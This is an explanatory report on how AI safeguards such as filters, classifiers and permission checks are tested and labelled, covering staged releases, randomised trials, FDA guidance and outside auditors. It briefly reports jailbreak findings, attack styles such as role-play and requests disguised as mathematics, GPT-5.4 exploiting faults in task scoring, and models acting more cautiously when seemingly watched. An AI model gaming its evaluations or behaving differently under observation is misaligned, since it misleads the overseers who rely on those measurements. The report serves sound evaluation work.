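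Attacks on a running system can expose faults that a component test would miss. During a bug-bounty programme in which Anthropic paid people to attack the prototype, the classifier correctly flagged the answers one participant obtained, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the flag. As a result, the participant seemed to have found a way past the prototype on all the test questions.

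Planted cases measure recall only on the kinds of harm that the tester thought of. They also provide little information about how a safeguard performs against attackers who keep learning. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers for a week. For five days nobody got through all eight levels, but on the last two days four participants did. One of them had found what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many questions. The rule of three does not apply here, because it assumes independent attempts with a constant chance of success, and an attacker who finds a strategy that works can keep using it.

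### Staged release and randomised comparison

In a staged release, the builder turns the safeguard on for a small share of users and extends it if nothing goes wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this with the safeguard for its AI agents. A new set of rules first runs in shadow mode, then blocks requests in a limited part of the traffic, and finally takes over. Engineers use the same frozen copy of the rules throughout and can return to the previous version immediately.

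A staged release actually blocks people, so it reveals complaints, repeated attempts and abandoned tasks. It is less useful for measuring rare harm, because one per cent of the traffic in the earlier example would include only about 40 harmful interactions. Even if reviewers read all 10,000 interactions and found that the filter had caught 30 of the 40, the interval for recall would run from about 60 to 86 per cent. The first users may also be employees or volunteers, who are unlikely to include many attackers.

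A randomised comparison assigns users by chance to one of two versions of a safeguard and counts the harm in each group. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval lacked this because users chose their own mode. The result also includes the effects of how people and agents react to being blocked. But if the count of harm depends on the safeguards' own flags, the version that detects more harm will appear to cause more.

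Detecting a change in rare harm requires very large test groups. If harm occurs in 10 of every 100,000 sessions, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 5 needs about 470,000 sessions in each group. To detect a fall from 10 to 9, it needs about 15 million. Pinterest reduces this burden by comparing predicted risk across all views instead of counting the few confirmed violations. The predictions come from a model adjusted to match a labelled random sample. This saves a lot of labelling, but the comparison could mislead if a new safeguard mainly removes the harm that the model recognises.

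### A randomised trial in breast screening

One randomised trial in medicine also measured what the test had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other, as Lund University explains, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each X-ray a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Every woman was screened, so the trial avoided the ethical problem of leaving a group unprotected. A test of safeguards can avoid the same problem by comparing a new version with the current one.

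The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. No labeller controls this count, since a missed tumour can grow and cause symptoms whatever the radiologists or the software decided. The nearest equivalent for the refund agent would be a complaint from a cardholder whose order number a thief had used.

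| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in recall was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, which ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, as the trial was designed to do. A report by ecancer presents the 12 per cent as a reduction achieved by the AI system, but the data don't establish that.

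The two measures of success differ more in case counts than in percentages. Applying the published rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing and would not have caused symptoms before the next screening.

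A safeguard could improve its measured recall in a similar way by flagging more requests that break the rules but would never have led to harm. Counting later harm avoids this problem, but it takes time and a lot of data. Even in a trial with more than 100,000 women, a difference of 12 per cent could still have been due to chance. Counting later harm can also leave out some misses, such as when a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions and nothing comes of it, or the police never learn where the instructions came from.

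### Incident and user reports

Reports from users are easy to collect and can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the security company Sangfor learns about new categories of harm mainly from its customers. A bank, for example, might notice that the filter lets through requests for gambling advice.

User reports can't provide a miss rate, because most misses go unreported. Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed user reports were only weakly correlated with the share of views that went to harmful content. They note that some people don't report content they were looking for. Someone who has tricked a chatbot into helping with a crime is even less likely to complain, while a customer who can't get a legitimate refund probably will. Reports therefore tend to over-represent false alarms. Fewer reports can mean that the safeguard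 has improved or that users have given up reporting.

Sangfor also searches live traffic for topics missing from its filter's training data. A program measures how much each conversation differs from the ten most similar training examples, groups the most unusual conversations and sends any group of 30 or more to staff. This can find a new kind of harm before a customer complains about it, but it can't find one that is very rare or looks like familiar traffic.

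### When nobody may read the cases

Most of these methods require someone to read live cases, which customers' contracts or privacy rules may forbid. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard* that major AI platforms offer arrangements in which the provider stores no data or restricts human review. A builder can limit review to users who have consented, but those users may not be typical. Planted cases avoid the privacy problem, though they don't show how the safeguard performs on real ones.

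CorrectGuard, from Microsoft, uses a second model to estimate whether each of a safeguard's decisions is correct. The second model is trained on labelled public data and then reads the private cases in place of a person. If even a model is not allowed to read the text, it gets a "fingerprint" instead, a string of ones and zeros that roughly represents the text's meaning, with random noise added to protect privacy.

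Faulkner and colleagues tested this on 13 public datasets and three publicly available filters, leaving one dataset out of training each time. The table shows how often each filter was right and how often the second model correctly predicted whether the filter was right.

| Filter | Filter's decisions that were right | Judged correctly by GPT-5.4, best version | Judged correctly from fingerprints |
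|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 72% |

The first column is also the baseline, because a second model that always judged the filter correct would be right exactly as often as the filter. GPT-5.4 did much better than that, while the fingerprints added almost nothing. But checking a yes-or-no answer means answering the question again, so the result mostly shows that GPT-5.4 classifies these texts better than the small filters do. This method also can't detect mistakes that both models make.

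CorrectGuard is also a poor way to estimate a filter's overall accuracy. Even the best of the versions that give a probability had an average gap of about 21 points between its confidence and how often the filter was right. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend it for ranking decisions by how likely they are to be wrong. With the best ranking for each filter, a builder could accept between 24 and 36 per cent of decisions while keeping the error rate among them to 10 per cent.

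The ranking could still help measure recall if a few authorised people are allowed to read a small number of cases. They could sample the doubtful decisions more often and use weights to correct for this, as Pinterest does. The weights would work even if the probabilities were wrong. If nobody is allowed to read any cases, this correction is impossible. Faulkner and colleagues also used only public data, so how well the ranking works on private traffic is unknown.

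### Error rates from Uber's agents

Uber's Persona Guardrail keeps each AI agent to its intended job by comparing requests and answers with a list of permitted purposes. Pal and colleagues report that in production it wrongly blocks less than 1 per cent and wrongly allows less than 2 per cent. They stress that the share of requests a safeguard blocks is not an error rate, because calculating an error rate requires labels.

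The paper's labelling method avoids several of the problems described earlier. A stronger model labels production cases without seeing the safeguard's decision. Reviewers then check the cases on which the two disagree, plus a sample of those on which they agree. Only that sample could reveal mistakes shared by both models. The paper doesn't identify the reviewers, give the number of cases or explain how it weights the sample. By the rule of three, a claim that the safeguard wrongly allows less than 2 per cent of forbidden requests requires testing at least 150 of them without a miss.

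The mix of forbidden requests in production is also unclear. When Uber's engineers were choosing a model, the one they now use approved 15 per cent of generic attacks on a typical agent but only 5 per cent of off-topic questions. The figure in production may be lower because the rules are better, or because most forbidden requests there are harmless off-topic questions. The labelling model also works from the same description of the agent's job as the safeguard, so if that description permits something it shouldn't, neither will flag it.

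### Retraining on reviewed errors

Sangfor's report gives no error rates for live traffic, but it describes how the company retrains its filter after staff confirm a new kind of failure. Staff collect at least 30 examples, and language models generate about 4,000 similar harmful and benign training cases. The retrained filter is ready within 16 to 24 hours. The same work used to take 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the generating models handle poorly.

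The table shows the filter's F1 scores, out of 100, on test sets for six of these threats.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before retraining on this threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Gambling advice | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58 | 69 | 97 |

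Retraining worked very well on the threat that prompted it but improved the filter much less on threats it had not yet encountered. On six general public benchmarks, the filter's scores changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points over the whole period. But the gains carried over to published attacks of the same three types as Sangfor's jailbreaks, where F1 rose from 71–82 to 92–97. Those sets contain only harmful cases, so they can't show whether false alarms increased.

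The test sets are probably less one-sided than the report suggests when it describes them as largely the filter's own errors. A filter that missed every harmful case in a set would have an F1 of zero, but the version in use when the role-play threat appeared already scored 87.

Sangfor also tried limiting the training cases for a new threat to those that the old version of the filter got wrong or was unsure about. F1 was then about 90 for gambling advice and 89 for role-play. Adding some cases that the old version already handled well raised both scores above 98 and, for gambling advice, cut the false-positive rate from 8.8 to 1.5 per cent. The old version's errors had mostly been letting gambling advice through, so training on its errors alone seems to have made the filter overcorrect.

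Uber revises its list of permitted purposes instead of retraining the model, and it tests each change on cases separate from the errors that prompted it. It never splits related conversations or near-copies between the two groups. In an experiment on three separate parts of the company's own benchmark, the share of forbidden messages that the safeguard allowed fell from 11.5 to 5.1 and then to 2.7 per cent. The second revision also increased the share of legitimate messages it blocked, from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent.

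This separation matters for live samples too. If the builder of the filter in the first example retrains it on the two misses that reviewers found, the new version will probably catch both. Testing it on the same 2,000 cases would then find no misses, although most of the others, estimated at about 993, might still get through. To find out, reviewers have to draw a new random sample from the cases that the retrained filter lets through.

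## Separating labelling and testing from building

Live samples need reference labels, just as recorded test sets do. A safeguard's builder can label the cases itself or give the work to people who are more independent. Using more independent labellers removes some of the errors that the labels and the safeguard can share, but it usually costs more.

### Five degrees of independence

| Who assigns the labels | Errors the labels can still share with the safeguard | Main cost |
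|---|---|---|
| The builder | The builder's idea of harm, its blind spots and its hopes for the result | Some staff time |
| A separate team in the same company | The company's policy and its interest in a good score | Staff who stay out of development |
| Paid labellers who use the builder's guideline | Whatever the guideline gets wrong | Fees and training |
| An outside body with its own cases and labels | Mistakes common to the whole field or to related language models | Often months of work, and access to the system |
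| A public authority | Harms that the official definitions leave out | Public money, legal powers and slow revision |

The engineers who built the permission check for the shop's refund agent know that it looks up order numbers and amounts. If they also label the test cases, they may well mark a thief's request as acceptable when it uses a stranger's order number. Labelling takes little time. At 90 seconds a case, roughly the pace of the students who labelled agents' runs for Jia and colleagues, three people could each label 1,000 cases in 75 hours of combined work.

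The shop's fraud department would be a better choice. Its staff don't know how the check works, and they have probably seen tricks that the engineers haven't. But they still work for a company that wants the check to pass, and they may have learned what counts as fraud from the same policy.

Paid outside labellers have less reason to care about the score, but if they follow the engineers' guideline, they will pass the thief too. A builder that rejects labels it dislikes can also teach the labellers its own view of the cases.

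An outside body that writes its own test cases is the first in this order to decide for itself what to look for. It might start from known refund frauds and so include the stolen order number. It can still share errors with the safeguard if it borrows cases from public benchmarks that the builder trained on, or labels its cases with a language model from the same family as the filter.

A public authority can run such tests itself or set conditions for tests that builders run. Its labels don't depend on a fee from the builder. But if the builder wrote the safeguard's rules straight from the authority's regulations, both the safeguard and the labels will miss any kind of harm the regulations omit.

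At all five levels, the builder can hide the safeguard's decisions from labellers with almost no extra work, by collecting the labels before running the safeguard. The medical trials with blinded and unblinded assessors suggest that hiding them helps.

*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), a talk by an MIT doctoral student, argues that companies need both internal and outside testers. Internal teams have expertise and deeper access, while outsiders are more independent and offer wider coverage. For example, a company's testers probably don't include a fluent speaker of every language its users write in. A builder could therefore label its own cases for everyday development and have outsiders label the cases used for its published scores. Violence-risk tools have had better results in studies by their own designers, which is a reason to have outsiders choose the cases and run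 the analysis as well.

### The FDA's advice on image-detection software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives detailed advice on labelling in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The guidance covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, such as possible tumours on a mammogram, for a clinician to examine. In a typical study, several clinicians (the readers) interpret the same images with and without the software. The company then compares their answers with reference labels, which may come from other clinicians, called "truthers".

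The FDA recommends that companies explain how they made the labels and why they chose that method. The labels may come from another device, an established test such as a biopsy, a follow-up examination or clinicians' judgement. If clinicians set them, the company should report:

- how many there were, with their qualifications and experience
- the instructions and criteria they received
- the patient information they used
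- how the company combined their opinions and dealt with disagreements.

Anthropic and Uber disclosed much less about the labels behind their figures for auto mode and Persona Guardrail.

The guidance also says that truthers should not be the study's readers. A clinician in both roles would be marked against their own opinion. The shop would have the same problem if the employee who answers the monitor's alerts also labelled the cases used to test how well the shop handles alerts.

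Test cases should be independent of those used to develop the software. A company may add diseased cases, or cases that clinicians find difficult, as long as they belong to the population the software is meant for. But the FDA doesn't recommend adding cases because of how the software performs on them. Suppose a filter catches 150 of 200 randomly chosen harmful cases. The builder then adds 100 harmful cases of a kind the filter handles well, and it catches 98. Measured recall rises from 75 to 83 per cent, although the filter hasn't changed. Adding a filter's known failures, as Sangfor did, distorts the score downwards.

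### Controls on reused test data

Medical images with reliable labels are hard to get, so companies want to reuse them. The FDA warns that repeated use of a test set can unintentionally tune software to it. It encourages companies that have retrained their software since the last test to collect new cases. Companies that want to reuse old cases should show that this doesn't bias the results unreasonably, and the FDA's guidance recommends several controls.

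| Control | How it works |
|---|---|
| Growing collection | The company draws test cases at random from a larger collection, adds to it over time and retires outdated images |
| Limit on reuse | Each case has a small, fixed number of permitted uses |
| Firewall | Only the team responsible for the regulatory assessment can see the cases |
| Summary results only | Developers learn the overall scores but not the result for each case |
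| Access log | The company records who used the data, under what conditions and with what summary result |
| New readers | Each new study uses different clinicians |

The log also has to include results the company never reported to the FDA, so that a reviewer can tell whether a recall of 94 per cent came from a single test or was the best of 20.

The company should also report results separately for cases it has used before and cases it hasn't. If a filter caught 94 per cent of the familiar harmful cases and 86 per cent of the new ones, the builder may have tuned it to the old set. Splitting the cases into smaller groups widens the confidence intervals, so a difference of this size could also be due to chance. An AI company could adopt nearly all of these controls without outside help, since they mainly require one team to keep data from another.

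### What the guidance leaves open

The guidance is not binding. A separate regulation requires makers of these products to describe test methods and datasets that they specified in advance, and to show that the software improves readers' performance. But even the guidance doesn't recommend using truthers from outside the company, or truthers who can't see the software's output. A company could apparently have its own doctors label the images while the software's marks are on the screen and still follow the recommendations on labelling.

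The FDA has some protection against this because it reviews companies' applications and invites them to submit study plans in advance, so an expert reviewer can object to a poor labelling method before the study starts. Someone who reads a filter's recall score in a company's blog post can't do that, so AI builders arguably need stricter separation than the FDA recommends.

### Labelling without seeing the predictions

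In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for permission checks and hid predictions from the labellers. Each of its 50 scenarios puts one action, such as a refund, in four contexts. The evidence permits the action in only two of them. In the others it doesn't, for example because someone has withdrawn permission. A check that blocks everything is therefore right only half the time.

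Three annotators with experience in security and access control labelled all 200 contexts independently, using a shared guideline. They read the same policy, request and evidence as the models, but did not see the models' predictions or one another's labels. All three agreed on 186 contexts. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.91.

The annotators discussed the remaining 14 contexts, and this changed the majority's answer in three. Afterwards, all 200 labels matched the answers the researchers were using for scoring, so the majority must originally have disagreed with those answers in only those three cases. The discussion may have corrected oversights, but if anyone taking part knew the researchers' answers, it may also have drawn the labels towards them. Only three labels changed, so the effect on any score would be small.

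The pairs of students in the study by Jia and colleagues agreed on only 80 per cent of agents' runs. Jing's annotators had an easier task, because each case came with a written policy and the evidence needed to apply it. The cases may have been fairly easy for models too, since two of the eight systems tested got all 160 right.

One of those two, GPT-OSS Safeguard, did worse on a further 1,215 requests from public examples. Policy engines, programs that apply formal access rules, labelled these requests. The filter agreed with the engines on 84.2 per cent of them and wrongly denied 174 of the 767 that the rules permitted. This test used different cases and a different rule format from the first, so the drop doesn't show that either set of labels was wrong.

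Anyone can reproduce labels from a policy engine, and the safeguard's decisions can't influence them, but the labels are only as good as the engine's rules.

Jing and colleagues tested other organisations' models and filters, so they had no safeguard of their own to defend. But they wrote the policies for the 50 scenarios themselves, so the annotators' agreement doesn't show whether a real company's policy would prevent harm.

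### Evaluation authorities

Even well-labelled test cases become less useful once a builder can study them. *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted organisation keep the test data secret and run the tests itself. The paper calls such a secured, automated set of tests an evaluation authority. A builder uploads its system, the authority runs it on the hidden cases, and the builder gets a report with overall results. Unlike the FDA's firewall, which separates teams within a company, this arrangement can keep the cases out of the company.

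The proposal came from audits that took several months per system and that nobody reused. An authority could instead repeat a test on each new version and on competing products. The researchers built a working example that compares how well three language models recognise personal names from different languages. They suspect that failures in this kind of task contributed to real moderation errors, including Facebook's failure to flag terrorist propaganda in Arabic, Somali and Swahili.

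Chadda and colleagues accept that summary results may hide the specific ways a system fails. They hope this will lead builders to fix the underlying problem instead of training on individual test cases. But a builder who learns only that its filter has 60 per cent recall in Somali knows where the problem is but still has to find the cause.

Keeping a test secret prevents tuning but doesn't correct wrong labels. It can also make them harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the cases, whereas Yang invites them to inspect AgentTrust's. The proposal also lets builders write tests, which saves money, although the researchers warn that builders are the most biased towards their own system's capabilities. In their example of how a company might respond to the Facebook failure, the team repairing the system collects posts that it should have flagged and uploads them as a new test. That team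 would know the cases and would have chosen the labels, so the test would be secret only from other companies.

An authority could reduce the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny by publishing its guideline and labelling method at the start and the test cases once it retires them. It would also have to limit how often a builder can submit new versions, since a builder who sees only summary scores can still pick a version that scored well by chance. Outside testers can apply the same idea on a smaller scale, as Apollo Research did with its held-out attacks on auto mode.

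### From test results to a release decision

An assessor who accepts the labels still has to judge whether the safeguard is good enough to release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers work through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, which attackers they have to withstand and what assumptions this involves. For example, a ban on cyberattacks in the usage policy becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
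2. List the planned safeguards, including those that block harmful behaviour, those that keep dangerous users out and those that maintain the others over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, for example from attacks by human testers, recorded datasets and automated attacks.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will discover new ways around the safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and justify the decision.

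In the third step, outsiders can either gather evidence themselves or assess evidence that the developer has gathered. Outsiders who only assess the developer's evidence are much less independent, because they also receive the developer's test cases and labels. Even those who run new tests will usually measure the safeguards against requirements that the developer wrote in the first step. The institute also sees value in asking outsiders to criticize the final justification, and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

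The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A hypothetical developer has testers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort an attacker would need to get past them. It enters this estimate, the results of tests of the AI system's dangerous capabilities, and assumptions about likely attackers into an "uplift model", which estimates how much real misuse the safeguards would discourage. The developer then compares the remaining risk with a threshold.

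Suppose 200 people a year would try to use a chatbot for some crime, and one in 20 of those who got its help would cause serious harm (these numbers are invented). Without safeguards, we would expect ten serious cases a year. If the safeguards took a week to defeat and only 20 people persisted until they succeeded, we would expect one. A developer with a threshold of two cases a year could release the system. If somebody then published a trick that defeated the safeguards in an hour, and 100 people used it successfully, the expected number would rise to five and the developer would have to respond. The institute therefore recommends measuring risk continuously after release, for example by paying people who report new attacks.

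This connects a test to a decision more directly than a recall figure can. But the result depends heavily on how many people give up, which a test of the safeguard doesn't measure. It also depends on labels, because somebody has to decide whether the answers testers extracted would have helped a criminal. A builder that makes those judgements alone could dismiss successful attacks as harmless.

### What OpenAI wants outside reports to include

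OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that reports state exactly which claim a test supports and which system the evaluators tested, including its tools and safeguards. Reports should also describe how the evaluators tried to draw out the behaviour, and with what budget. For example, a claim that a safeguard resists experts requires testing it with the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. A few simple prompts would support only a narrower claim.

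OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked that their results were valid. When the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results implied that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some apparent successes by exploiting faults in the tasks or the scoring. When those runs were no longer labelled as successes, the estimate fell by more than half, to about six hours.

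In the study by Jing and colleagues, one safeguard configuration using a small model blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but in 58 of those cases only because the system couldn't read the model's answer. The same configuration let through just ten of the 80 permitted actions.

OpenAI tells evaluators to look for incorrect reference answers, among other problems, but its list of what to report doesn't include who wrote or labelled the cases. One of its own examples shows why this matters. Experts at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests in the test, but OpenAI had supplied those requests. A successful attack reveals a real weakness whoever chose the request. If the experts had found nothing, however, the result would have applied only to harms that OpenAI had thought to include.

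### The auditors due by the end of 2026

In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety and promised to bring in outsiders. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord's layers of oversight in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026): internal risk reviews, then outside auditors and evaluators, and finally company boards that independently review the auditors' reports.

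The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on December 3 after meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines details from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
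| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan reported on December 6 that the commitments were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. According to Reuters, the controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, so they could well include monitors and permission checks. But none of the five commitments mentions test cases or labels, so a company could meet the first deadline for auditors by hiring a firm that never looks at either.

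### Objections to outside testing

An auditor paid by the company under audit has a reason to please it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could assess controls it had helped design. Desai recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they start and submit their work to independent quality review. The gap in the accord is real, though Desai's own company sells accredited assessments and might gain from stricter rules.

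Evaluators can face social as well as financial pressure. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objects that such people make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Labelling is easier to protect than most audit work, because labellers don't need to work inside the company. They can also hand in their labels before anyone calculates a score, under a contract that commits the builder to publishing the result.

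Auditors may see too little to reach a useful conclusion. Desai warns that customers can mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Chiodo adds that a million documents are no more useful than none if auditors can't talk to the people who built the system. Limited access is a serious problem for anyone measuring coverage or the response to alerts. Checking the labels requires much less access. Auditors mainly need the cases, the guideline, the safeguard's decisions and someone who can explain the policy.

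Testing conditions can also mislead auditors who have good access. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who they seemed to be talking to, and were more cautious with people from AI companies. If an agent is more careful with an auditor than with ordinary users, the audit may expose a monitor to fewer harmful actions than normal use would.

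Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since published attacks can help criminals and published test cases can help builders tune their filters. Amodei would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but not merely unfavourable findings. Edwards replies that companies will make such decisions for political and commercial reasons. Whichever of them is right, a builder can explain how it made its labels without publishing any dangerous cases.

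Outsiders also know the policy less well than the builder does, so the builder should be able to challenge their labels by supplying facts. The outsiders should still make the final decision. Since builders will mostly challenge labels that hurt their score, the outsiders should recheck a random sample of cases where the label and the safeguard agree. They should also report the scores before and after any corrections.

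Qualified people are scarce too. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs expertise to match every role in development. Outsiders may therefore have time to relabel only part of a corpus, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the invented corpus of 1,000 cases from the first section, the safeguard passed 760 cases labelled benign and had a measured recall of 90 per cent. Suppose outsiders reread 100 of those 760 and find no mistakes. By the rule of three, about 23 of the 760 could still be harmful, which would reduce recall to 81 per cent. If they reread 300 and found no mistakes, recall could still be as low as about 87 per cent.

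### What a report should disclose about its labels

A report that gives a safeguard's score should include:

- the labelling guideline, who wrote it and whether that person also worked on the safeguard
- how many people labelled the cases, their expertise, their employer and who paid them
- whether they could see the safeguard's decisions, one another's labels or a model's suggestions
- the name of any model that assigned labels, its relationship to the safeguard and how people checked its work
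- how often labellers agreed before any discussion, how they settled disagreements and how many labels changed
- which cases the builder dropped or relabelled after seeing results, with the score before and after
- who chose the cases, how often the builder had already tested on them and the score on unused cases
- which labels have support from evidence outside the case, such as a bank's investigation of a refund.
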